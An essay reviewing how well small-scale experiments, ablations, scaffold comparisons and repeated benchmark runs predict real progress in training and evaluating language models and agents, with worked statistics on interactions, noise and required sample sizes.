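Some changes help much more at full size than in any small test. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the efficiency of training language models improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find which inventions were responsible by removing the main ones from a small transformer, one or several at a time. The inventions they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

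They think most of the missing improvement appears only at scale. They compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, using models with up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves to the scale of a large 2023 training run gives a factor of about 350. But the smaller refinements made to the transformer since 2017 helped about equally at every size tested, so a small test would have measured their benefit correctly.

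The other large gain came from correcting a scaling law. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used a scaling law to work out how developers should divide a growing compute budget, and concluded that most of it should go into more parameters and much less into more text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to choices that matter mainly in small models, such as which parameters to count and how to adjust the settings at each size. Lourie and colleagues say that the 2020 rule led developers to under-train their early large models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the two rules perform about equally well within the range of the 2020 experiments, but the gap between them widens at larger scales. They estimate that the correction reduced the compute needed at 2023 scale by a factor of 3.7, assuming that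 developers had followed the 2020 rule.

On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the new division of the budget make up 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues can account for. They infer that researchers may struggle to recognise a transformative idea before using a lot of compute on it, and that some ideas might even worsen results in a small test but improve them at full size.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from very small experiments to show that small experiments understate large gains, which weakens their evidence that small tests mislead. They acknowledge that a more thorough search for LSTM settings could change the slopes. Ho and colleagues, who fitted statistical models to published results, found that changes in the exponent had contributed very little. I think the growth from 7.9 to 29 is fairly solid, because it comes from models that Gundlach and colleagues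 actually trained, but the factor of 350 is much less certain.

Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but suggest a different reason for it. Researchers may have developed methods that help large models most because compute was growing and they expected to use it. If so, the pattern is partly a result of what they chose to look for. If the supply of chips had been fixed, they might have looked for improvements that work at the sizes they could train, and their small tests would have been a better guide.

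### From loss to abilities

Developers care about loss mainly because lower loss tends to go with greater ability. To predict a benchmark score, they often fit a second curve that converts loss into a score, and this step is much less reliable than the first. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project. Scores on 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough to extrapolate. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

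The 39% figure is specific to that project's set-up. Ten of the tasks also appeared in *DataDecide*, and three of those behaved differently there, including one that went from an irregular pattern to a clean trend. Loss itself is an unreliable guide when the training data changes. Lourie, Hu and Cho give an example with two training collections and CoQA, a question-answering benchmark. At the same loss, which collection gave better answers depended on whether they measured the loss on web pages or on computer code.

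For this reason, Lourie and colleagues (2026) recommend small tests for changes to the model but not for changes to the data. This doesn't necessarily contradict *DataDecide*, where small models chose data fairly well, because Magnusson and colleagues ranked the collections by benchmark results and didn't try to predict the scores. A team can rank two collections correctly even if it predicts both scores incorrectly.

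Even when the training data is held fixed, models with similar losses can have very different benchmark scores. Lourie and colleagues assume that two models with the same training data and the same loss have the same abilities, but Zhao and colleagues found an exception. One of their variants, Sigmoid Attention, had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's but scored 16 percentage points lower on the benchmarks. A team that looked only at loss would still have ranked it below the baseline, but would have thought the gap was small.

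When a small model can't do a task at all, its score doesn't help researchers choose between changes. A finer measure sometimes fixes this. Magnusson and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which can rise long before the model gets anything right, instead of counting correct answers. On two coding benchmarks, this raised the share of correct choices between changes based on small models from little better than guessing to about 80%, but it made almost no difference on two mathematics benchmarks.

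Long tasks are even harder to test on a small model. Suppose that a task takes 100 steps, that one mistake ruins it, and that mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 1 in 38,000. If a change raises the weaker model's reliability to 93% per step, the model finishes about 1 in 1,400, so a test with a few hundred attempts would probably show no successes before or after the change. The team could score single steps instead, but then it would miss whether the model notices its mistakes and recovers from them, which may be what the change was meant to improve. Khatri and colleagues leave agent tasks to future work, and none of the other studies here tests them either.

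Small-model tests often mislead on some questions but are mostly reliable on others. A well-tuned small model is a good guide to the loss of a model perhaps ten times its size, and a fairly good guide to which of two datasets is better. It is a poor guide to how large a gain will be at much larger scales, and it provides little evidence about long tasks or abilities it lacks. Such tasks and abilities are a growing part of what developers want to improve.

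A team that promotes a bad change will usually find out at the next size up, after paying for a larger test. But if it drops a good change like recipe B, it never runs the test that would have shown the mistake.

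## Why parts that interact are hard to test one at a time

A team can drop a good change even after testing it at full size, if the change helps only alongside another that the team hasn't made. Two changes interact when their effect together differs from the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = score with both − score with A alone − score with B alone + score with neither

Suppose a model scores 60 on a benchmark. It scores 59 with change A, 59 with change B and 66 with both. If the effects added up, the pair would score 58, so the interaction is 8 points. A team that tests one change at a time would reject both changes and keep the original model. Hugging Face's practice of adding each successful change to the baseline wouldn't help, because neither A nor B would get into the baseline.

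Interactions like this have ordinary causes. For example, a wider network usually needs a lower learning rate, so widening the network alone can make training unstable. Lowering the rate alone can slow training, but making both changes may give a better model.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scoring scale, and some apparent interactions come from the scale itself. If two changes each raise a score of 60 by 10%, and together raise it to 72.6, they interact by 0.6 points but not at all in percentage terms. On a benchmark that stops at 100, two changes that each add 6 points to a score of 90 can't add 12 together.

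### What it costs to test combinations

Ten yes-or-no changes give 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2) and 1,024 combinations (2¹⁰). At $750 for one of Hugging Face's small runs, with no repeats, the options cost:

| What the team trains | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline and each change alone | 11 | $8,250 |
| A twelve-run fractional design | 12 | $9,000 |
| The baseline, each change alone and every pair | 56 | $42,000 |
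| Every combination | 1,024 | $768,000 |

A well-funded team could afford any of these on a small model. But GPT-4.5's final training run cost roughly $500 million, and at that price the 56 runs that cover every pair would cost $28 billion.

In a fractional design, the team trains only a chosen few of the combinations. The statisticians Plackett and Burman published a twelve-run version in 1946 that can estimate the effects of ten changes. Each change is on in six runs and off in the other six, and for any two changes, each of the four on-off combinations occurs in three runs. To estimate the effect of change A, the team averages the six runs with A and subtracts the average of the six without it. The other changes are on equally often in both groups, so their separate effects cancel. Because every run contributes to every estimate, the twelve runs give answers as precise as a team testing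 one change at a time would get from 66 runs (six of the baseline and six of each change).

The saving depends on the changes not interacting much. Twelve runs give twelve numbers, which are enough to estimate an overall average and the effects of ten changes, but not the 45 pairwise interactions between them. Any interactions get mixed into the estimates for single changes.

A smaller design shows how this happens. Take A and B from the example above and add C, a change that does nothing. The team trains one model with only A, which scores 59, one with only B, which scores 59, one with only C, which scores 60, and one with all three, which scores 66. The two models with C average 63 and the two without it average 59, so C seems to add 4 points. The same calculation gives A and B 3 points each, so the team would correctly keep both, but it would also keep C. In the twelve-run design, the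 error is smaller but affects more changes. The interaction between A and B would raise or lower the estimate for each of the other eight changes by about 1.3 points.

A standard design with 128 runs can separate the interactions between every pair of changes if interactions among three or more changes are negligible. But in AI training, a single change that makes training collapse can ruin half the runs in a fractional design, because half of them include that change.

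### Adding a part or taking it away

Researchers can measure what a part contributes by adding it to a baseline or by removing it from a finished system. The two measurements differ by the size of the interaction. In the example, A contributes −1 point when it is added to the baseline, but +7 points when measured by removing it from the model that has both changes.

Changes that fix the same problem produce the opposite pattern. If the baseline scores 60 and the model scores 66 with A, with B or with both, then adding either change to the baseline gains 6 points, but removing just one from the model that has both leaves the score at 66. A team that tested only removals might conclude that neither change mattered and drop both.

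Both patterns seem to occur in Rainbow, an agent from DeepMind that learns to play Atari video games. It extends DQN, an earlier agent that looks at the screen, estimates how much reward each possible move will bring, and learns by replaying stored moments of play. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined six published improvements to DQN:

- double Q-learning, which corrects a tendency to overestimate the value of moves
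- prioritized replay, which replays more often the moments from which there is most to learn
- dueling networks, which estimate the value of the situation separately from the advantage of each move
- multi-step learning, which learns from several rewards in a row instead of one
- distributional learning, which predicts the range of possible returns as well as the average
- noisy nets, which put randomness into the network so that the agent tries new things

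"Rainbow: Combining Improvements in Deep Reinforcement Learning" scored agents by their median over 57 Atari games, on a scale where random play gets 0% and a human expert gets 100%. The combined agent, Rainbow, reached 223%. The paper then tested versions of Rainbow with one improvement removed at a time.

| Improvement | Score without it | Score with it | Effect of removing it from Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
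| Double Q-learning | 79% | 117% | Little difference |
| Prioritized replay | 117% | 140% | Large drop |
| Dueling networks | 117% | 151% | No significant difference |
| Distributional learning | 79% | 164% | Drop, though a smaller one |
| Noisy nets | 79% | 118% | Drop, smaller again |
| Multi-step learning | no separate score | no separate score | Large drop |

(The agents with prioritized replay and dueling networks already used double Q-learning, so their starting point is 117%.)

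Dueling networks added 34 points to the simpler agent but nothing measurable to Rainbow. Adding prioritized replay helped less than adding dueling networks, but removing it from Rainbow caused one of the two largest drops. The five separate gains add up to 219 points, which would have raised DQN's score to 298% even without multi-step learning. Rainbow scored well below that, so the improvements probably overlapped.

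This comparison is rough because some of the scores come from other papers, which used their own code, and because medians may not add up even when the effects in each game do. In a second test, which started each game from a position a human player had reached, prioritized replay added 18 points and dueling networks only 7, so the contrast between them was weaker.

Hessel and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why double Q-learning made little difference in Rainbow. Rainbow's distributional learning can only represent returns between −10 and +10, and actual returns were often higher, so the agent underestimated them. This may have cancelled the overestimation that double Q-learning corrects. The researchers expect double Q-learning to matter more if somebody widens that range, so a team that dropped it could need it again after changing a different part.

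One full run of Rainbow took about ten days on one GPU. If each of the 57 games needs its own run, testing Rainbow and its six ablations took about 11 GPU-years, and testing all 64 combinations of the six improvements would take about 100. The results may not hold on other benchmarks, either. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) re-examined the same improvements and, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), argued that smaller benchmarks can reveal different interactions between them.

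In recent work on language models, Khatri and colleagues first tested changes to a baseline in shorter runs. They then combined the best changes into a recipe with eight parts and removed one part at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. They report that these removals confirmed what each part contributed, and the recipe beat the four published recipes they compared it with. Choosing parts mostly by separate tests therefore worked well, though nobody knows whether some untried combination is better. Testing all 256 possible combinations in runs of that size would have taken about 4 million GPU-hours, ten times as much as the whole study.

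### Cognitive synergy

A team needs a finished system before it can remove parts from it. In 2011 nobody had anything close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as versatile as a person. Ben Goertzel was trying to build one in a project called OpenCog, which combined several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) argued from three premises that interactions between parts make it very hard to measure such a project's progress.

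1. Human-level intelligence, on limited computing power, depends on several components working together. They call this cognitive synergy.

2. A partial set of components performs poorly. In their illustration, ten components give human-level intelligence, eight give a badly impaired system, and six or seven can hardly do anything.

3. For any given task, somebody can write a simpler specialised program that does better than the partial set. A component that has to cooperate with many others is harder to build and more complicated than one that works alone, so the specialised program has an easier job.

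If all three are true, tests of intermediate progress are misleading, because specialised programs with no prospect of becoming generally intelligent will beat an unfinished system that is on the right track. Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that "one shouldn't worry all that much about producing compelling intermediary results". They present this as a qualitative hypothesis and say the real situation is surely less strict than a case where ten components must all be present.

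Standard experimental designs are useless in the strict version, because only 56 of the 1,024 combinations include eight or more of the ten components. Adding any one or two components to an empty system does nothing. The twelve-run design would also fail, because nearly all of its runs include only about half of the components.

Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, took the argument further in the comments. Developers want a small improvement in behaviour to need only a small change in mechanism. Loosemore thought the mapping from possible mechanisms to possible behaviours was often so uneven that a small improvement would need a massive change, which nobody might ever find. He thought this happened inside components as well as between them. He proposed staying close to the design of the human mind, on the theory that evolution had found a range of mechanisms where the mapping is fairly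 smooth. Goertzel agreed that the mapping was uneven but thought careful design could get around the problem.

One objection is that this argument excuses any project with nothing to show. Goertzel and Wigmore deny wanting to avoid tests and say they would celebrate a good one, but their motives don't answer the objection. If a promising project and a hopeless one both produce poor results for years, a funder can't use those results to tell them apart, and the case for the promising one has to rest entirely on theory.

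The conclusion is also broader than the premises support. They explain why a test would wrongly favour a specialised program over an unfinished general one, but they don't rule out comparing two versions of the same unfinished system, unless both score too close to zero for the test to distinguish them. Goertzel conceded much of this in the comments, writing that people who accept a particular approach can measure progress within it.

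He also thought it might work to test systems by giving them a wide range of unannounced tasks and watching them learn. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very badly until their components were nearly complete, then make one large jump and improve steadily after that. His prediction makes the hypothesis testable, at least in principle.

Adams, Arel, Goertzel and colleagues (2012) took a softer position in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They considered a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI practically impossible, and warned that a design that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the rest. They still proposed seven scenarios as milestones.

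### Studying a system in parts

Herbert Simon gave reasons for more optimism in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning the links within each part are much stronger than the links between parts. Each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends only on the overall behavior of the others. In a building with well-insulated rooms, for example, the air within each room soon reaches an even temperature, while differences between rooms take much longer to disappear.

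Simon thought such systems were common because they are easier to build. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have a thousand pieces each. The first has to assemble each watch in one sitting, because an unfinished watch falls apart whenever a customer interrupts him. The second builds stable units of about ten pieces and joins those into larger units, so he loses only the unit he is working on when he is interrupted. If each watchmaker has a 1% chance of being interrupted while adding a piece, the first takes thousands of times as long to finish a watch.

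The watchmaker example gives an answer to Goertzel and Wigmore. The watchmaker can check that a unit of ten pieces holds together and turns smoothly, even though the unit can't tell the time. In the same way, an AI team could test whether a memory component retrieves the right record, without needing a half-built system to do a whole job. This works only if the team knows what the component should do, and if a component that does it well also works well in the finished system.

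Machine learning often breaks that second condition. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google summarized the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything." Training adjusts all of a model's parameters together, so changing one input may change the weight the model gives to every other input. They applied the same principle to settings, choice of data and nearly every other adjustment. Even when models are trained separately and a system averages their outputs, improving one model can make the average worse if its remaining mistakes now coincide with the others'.

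Sculley and colleagues' slogan and Simon's theory can both be true, because a change that affects everything may affect most things very little. The cost of research depends on how large the interactions are. Engineers can also reduce these interactions. With muTransfer, for example, teams no longer have to test learning rate and width together.

### What language models show

Language models' loss falls smoothly as training compute grows. Each larger model was also useful enough to justify building the next, so developers had plenty of evidence of progress along the way. If the strong form of Goertzel and Wigmore's argument applied to language models, they would instead have been nearly useless until some critical point and then improved suddenly.

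Smooth scaling is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a larger model of the same design has the same components as a smaller one. Swapping components is the closest thing to a direct test. Most of the modified transformers that Zhao and colleagues trained did about as well as the original or better. If every part had depended on every other, more of them would have failed. But the researchers mostly replaced one working part with another rather than removing it.

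The premise about specialised programs has held up least well. General language models replaced many specialised programs for translation, summarising and answering questions long before they could do most of what people can do.

Long tasks behave somewhat as Goertzel and Wigmore expected. Suppose a task needs five independent abilities, such as planning, using tools and noticing mistakes, and a system has a 60% chance of getting each one right. It completes 8% of its attempts. Raising one ability to 90% increases the success rate to 12%, and raising all five increases it to 59%. Adding the five separate gains to the starting 8% would give only 27%. But each improvement multiplies the success rate by 1.5, whichever abilities the team has already improved. A test with enough attempts would therefore detect each improvement, and a team working on one ability at a time would keep all five. Changes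 like A and B are the concern, because they do harm when made separately.

### Models and scaffolds

Current agents support a weaker version of the argument. An agent's score belongs to the model, its scaffold and its budget of time and tokens together. (Many researchers call the scaffold a harness.)

The scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. That is a difference of 9.5 points, while papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as real advances in models. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds. The range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 was only 73.2% to 77.6%, so stronger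 models may depend less on their scaffolds.

If one scaffold were better than another by the same amount for every model, researchers could test models in either one and get the same ranking. They can't if the scaffold's effect depends on the model. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks. Two models in two of the scaffolds scored:

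| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.7 | 64.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads by 8.7 points in Claude Code and trails by 3.0 in OpenClaw, an interaction of 11.7 points. To find unusual pairings across all 70 combinations, Yao and colleagues calculated

interaction = score − model's average − scaffold's average + overall average

Kimi-K3's score in Claude Code was 7 points below the roughly 67 points predicted from the averages. The largest mismatch was for Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. The top of the ranking varied less across scaffolds, with GPT-5.6 Sol first in six of the seven.

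Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of these differences are due to chance. They also checked whether the interactions were useful by choosing the best scaffold for each model on some tasks and testing it on other tasks. Compared with using one scaffold for all models, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 percentage points but hardly changed the average score.

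Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, are the most sceptical. They ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, and repeated runs with nothing changed. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome on about 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On the larger set of easier tasks, eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds ruled out a difference of more than 5 points with 90% confidence.

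They still found a few real interactions. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, but led one of them by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. Qwen's loss went along with answers that hit a limit on length, which OpenCode didn't continue. In that case the score depended on the model, the scaffold and the budget all at once. (Liu and Han found that the difference in price between scaffolds depends on the model too.)

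Models sometimes rank in the same order even when the scaffold changes. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models 36 long research and engineering tasks in three scaffold settings, with three attempts at each task. The order was the same in all three settings, though three models is a small sample. The scaffold mainly affected how consistent the models were. In a separate experiment, giving models notes from earlier tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017, enough to change the order of the models.

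Smaller studies also find that the best scaffold depends on the model. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), which tests scientific work, it also depended on the field. One model did better on biology and chemistry in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, but better on physics in Claude Code. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on compliance with banking rules. One came first in one scaffold and last in another, but the margins of error overlapped and the test for interaction fell just short of statistical significance.

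The broadest analysis covers about 30,000 attempts from nine benchmarks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how reliably each benchmark ranks models. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1:

reliability = M ÷ (M + T ÷ t + S ÷ s + R ÷ (t × s))

M is how much models differ overall, T is how much those differences vary between tasks, S is how much they vary between scaffolds, and R is everything else, including chance. The benchmark has t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the terms with T and R but doesn't change S ÷ s, so it can't make up for testing in too few scaffolds.

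The benchmarks ranked complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but ranked the models themselves with a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84. Unlimited tasks would have raised the figures for models by at most 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, only from 0.148 to 0.153. By the formula, raising that benchmark's reliability to 0.75 would take more than a dozen scaffolds, with every model run in each.

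The low figures are uncertain because most of the benchmarks used only two scaffolds. They also seem to conflict with Liu and Han's results. One likely reason is that Liu and Han compared three mature, general-purpose products on coding tasks, while many of the scaffolds in Hardy and colleagues' data were written for a single benchmark.

A developer that sells a model with its own scaffold can avoid much of this by testing only the complete product, but it still has to decide which changes to make to each part. When engineers try a new model in a scaffold tuned for the old one, or a new scaffold with the old model, they are testing each change separately. Liu and Han cite a finding that models fine-tuned in one scaffold lose as much as 29 points when moved to another, far more than models without that training. If developers do more of this training, models will depend more on their scaffolds,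 and tests of either one alone will become less reliable.

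## How many repetitions a reliable comparison needs

A benchmark score depends partly on chance. If a model scores 60 and a version with one change scores 59, the change may have hurt the model, or the two versions may be equally good. To find out, researchers have to repeat the test, and what they need to repeat depends on where the randomness comes from.

### Where the luck comes from

A benchmark's questions are a sample of the questions its creators could have asked, and another sample might suit a model better or worse. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In training, the seed usually fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so a new seed produces a slightly different model. The test environment can also fail, for example when a website times out.

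| Source of variation | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Choice of questions | More questions |
| Randomness in the answers | More questions, or more attempts at each |
| Training seed | New training runs |
| Temporary faults in the environment | More questions, or more attempts at each |
| Permanent faults, such as a wrong answer key | Repairing the benchmark |

Faults are common in tests of agents. Hugging Face reports environment errors in roughly 40% of runs on two benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests many agents under the same conditions.

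Testers sometimes try to remove randomness from a model's answers by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls it, to zero. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that agents' scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at higher temperatures, because small differences in how chips round numbers can change a token. In one case, the model Qwen3-32B attempted the same software repair twice, and its outputs matched for 93 tokens. In one attempt it then searched a single file and put the fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and succeeded.

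### The number of questions

To compare two models' success rates, a team needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

independent questions for each model, where p is the success rate and d is the gap the team wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the models are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size d, which statisticians call 80% power. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is p(1 − p), and the 2 is there because both models' scores vary.

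When models answer around 70% of questions correctly, detecting a 5-point gap between two of them takes about 1,300 questions per model, and detecting a 1-point gap takes about 33,000. With the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the smallest gap a team could reliably detect is about 8 points.

Benchmark questions often aren't independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that this made the uncertainty in a DROP score three times as large as the usual formula gives, so the test is only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. Standard error bars also usually understate the uncertainty dramatically on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, according to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*.

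### Asking both models the same questions

If one model takes an easy exam and another takes a hard one, part of the gap between them comes from the exams. Giving both the same exam removes much of that part:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance

The covariance is higher when the two models tend to do well and badly on the same questions. In one example, Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5 and no randomness in the answers, and calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. The correct number is about 730, because a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance and Miller reduced it by only a third. If the two models answered different sets of questions, it would take about 1,450.

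Pairing gives a similar reduction with real models. Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p), half the unpaired figure. Detecting the 5-point gap then takes about 660 questions, and detecting the 1-point gap takes about 16,500.

When questions are scarce, a team can also average several answers to each one. On HumanEval, which has 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. Averaging has a limit because it doesn't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions. In another of Miller's examples, two answers per question cut the variance of a model's score by a third and four cut it by half,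 but no number of answers could cut it by more than two-thirds.

### Repeating an agent's test

Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a combination's best and worst run was between 2.2 and 6.0 points. The standard deviation, which measures how far a run typically falls from the average, was usually about 1.5 points. If s is that standard deviation, each agent needs

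runs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2s² ÷ d²

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs per agent and a 1-point gain takes 36. Thirty-six runs of 500 tasks is 18,000 attempts for each agent. This only tells researchers which agent is better at those 500 tasks. To learn which is better at software repair in general, they would also have to account for how much the result depends on the choice of tasks.

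### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two agents can have the same average score but behave very differently. Suppose one agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others, while another has an even chance on every task. Both average 50%. Over eight attempts at each task, the first agent succeeds every time on half of the tasks, while the second does so on only 0.4% of all tasks.

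*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measured how consistently models complete simulated customer service tasks. GPT-4o completed about 60% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but only about 25% in all of eight attempts. If it had had a 60% chance on every task, it would have completed fewer than 2% of them all eight times. So it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally.

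Newer agents still perform inconsistently when they repeat a task. On *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-step work with real products, Kimi-K3 solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 58.8% all three times. Scores on individual tasks can vary more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense claim and 0.10 on another.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model on each task five times. They also reworded the tasks, made tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were. Reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, a test of general assistant work. Recent models predicted their own success more accurately, but their results were still inconsistent.

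Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The result may also come from how they measure consistency. They average (2 × success rate − 1)² over all tasks, so a task that a weak model never solves counts as perfectly consistent. They also used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each.

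One group of researchers had to leave out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in them. Running those tasks more times would not have fixed the errors. According to Hugging Face, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original airline tasks.

### Training again with a new seed

Adding questions makes the score for one trained model more precise, but it doesn't show how a second model trained the same way would score. For the fine-tuning project in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the choice of questions on a 1,000-item benchmark gave an error of about ±3.4 points. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large, so the researchers had been reporting differences too small for their test to detect.

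Other projects found a wide range of seed effects. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that changing the seed can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents tried to improve small models, most standard deviations across seeds were 1 to 3 points, and the largest was 6.9.

Averages over many benchmarks are steadier than scores on single benchmarks. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), three versions of a 1.6-billion-parameter model differed by as much as 1.7 points on one benchmark but by only 0.2 points on the average of ten. The versions shared the first 90% of their training, so fully separate runs would probably differ more. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein studied 50 runs of models with up to 410 million parameters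 and found that training was mostly consistent, with a few outliers.

The formula for agents' runs also works for training runs, with s as the standard deviation between seeds. If s is 1 point, detecting a 1-point gain takes 16 training runs for each version. At $750 each, the cost of Hugging Face's small run, the 32 runs would cost $24,000. If the runs were the size of GPT-4.5's, at roughly $500 million each, they would cost $16 billion. With only three seeds for each version, the smallest detectable gap is about 2.3 points. If s is half a point, four runs for each version are enough to detect a 1-point gain.

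Teams can save some of these runs by using the same seeds for both versions. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a test of training a model on artificial text before ordinary text. At 3 billion parameters, the baseline's average score varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, but the gain over the baseline with the same seed was always between 1.7 and 1.9 points. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports that the same kind of method helped in some runs and hurt in others, often with an identical set-up. The results don't directly conflict, because most of the second paper's published comparisons use models with 154 million parameters, and it measures training efficiency in several languages. But a team that ran one small test could have concluded either that the method helps or that it hurts.

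At larger sizes, researchers often run each version once and assume that the noise is no worse than in their small models. *ReScraper* (2026), a project on cleaning web text, trained models with five seeds on each of two datasets, but only at the smallest size because of the cost. The worst run on one dataset beat the best run on the other, so its advantage was clearly real at that size.

### Benchmarks too noisy to guide development

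Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheaper way to tell whether a benchmark is steady enough to use. They calculated

signal-to-noise ratio = (best model's score − worst model's score) ÷ variation between checkpoints

with both parts divided by the average score. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model during training, and the variation is the standard deviation over the last few. Measuring it needs no extra training. By training 20 billion-parameter models, the researchers found that benchmarks with more variation between checkpoints also had more variation between seeds.

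They then used small models to choose between training datasets, as in *DataDecide*, and checked the choices against billion-parameter models. Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio led to correct choices more often (the correlation was 0.79). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with a ratio of only 1.2, choices based on models with 150 million parameters were correct 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

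Heineman and colleagues raised that figure to 77% by measuring the probability of the correct answer. *DataDecide* found that this gave almost no benefit on mathematics. The results probably differ because Heineman and colleagues seem to have ranked the large models by probability too, so their result doesn't show that the chosen data led to more correct answers.

A larger benchmark can also be worse. Sixteen subjects from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, led to better choices than the full set did. Half of the 20 subjects with the most faulty questions were also among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios.

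### What eight repeats cost

A single round of tests for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000. Hugging Face points out that eight rounds would cost about $320,000. Nobody has paid for this, but the leaderboard's team has paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

If an agent's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as on SWE-bench Verified, one run of each agent is enough to reliably detect a gap of about 6 points, and eight runs of each are enough to detect a gap of about 2. Detecting a 1-point gap would take 36 runs of each and cost $1.4 million. Many of the leaderboard's benchmarks have fewer tasks than SWE-bench Verified, so they would probably need more runs.

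### How noise slows research

Suppose a team tests 100 changes to an agent. Ten raise its score by 1 point, ten lower it by 1 point, and the other 80 don't change it. The standard deviation is again 1.5 points, and the effects are additive.

| What the team keeps | Runs per version | Helpful changes kept | Harmful changes kept | Useless changes kept | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever scores higher | 1 | 7 | 3 | 40 | 4 points |
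| Statistically significant gains | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | under 1 point |
| Statistically significant gains | 36 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 8 points |

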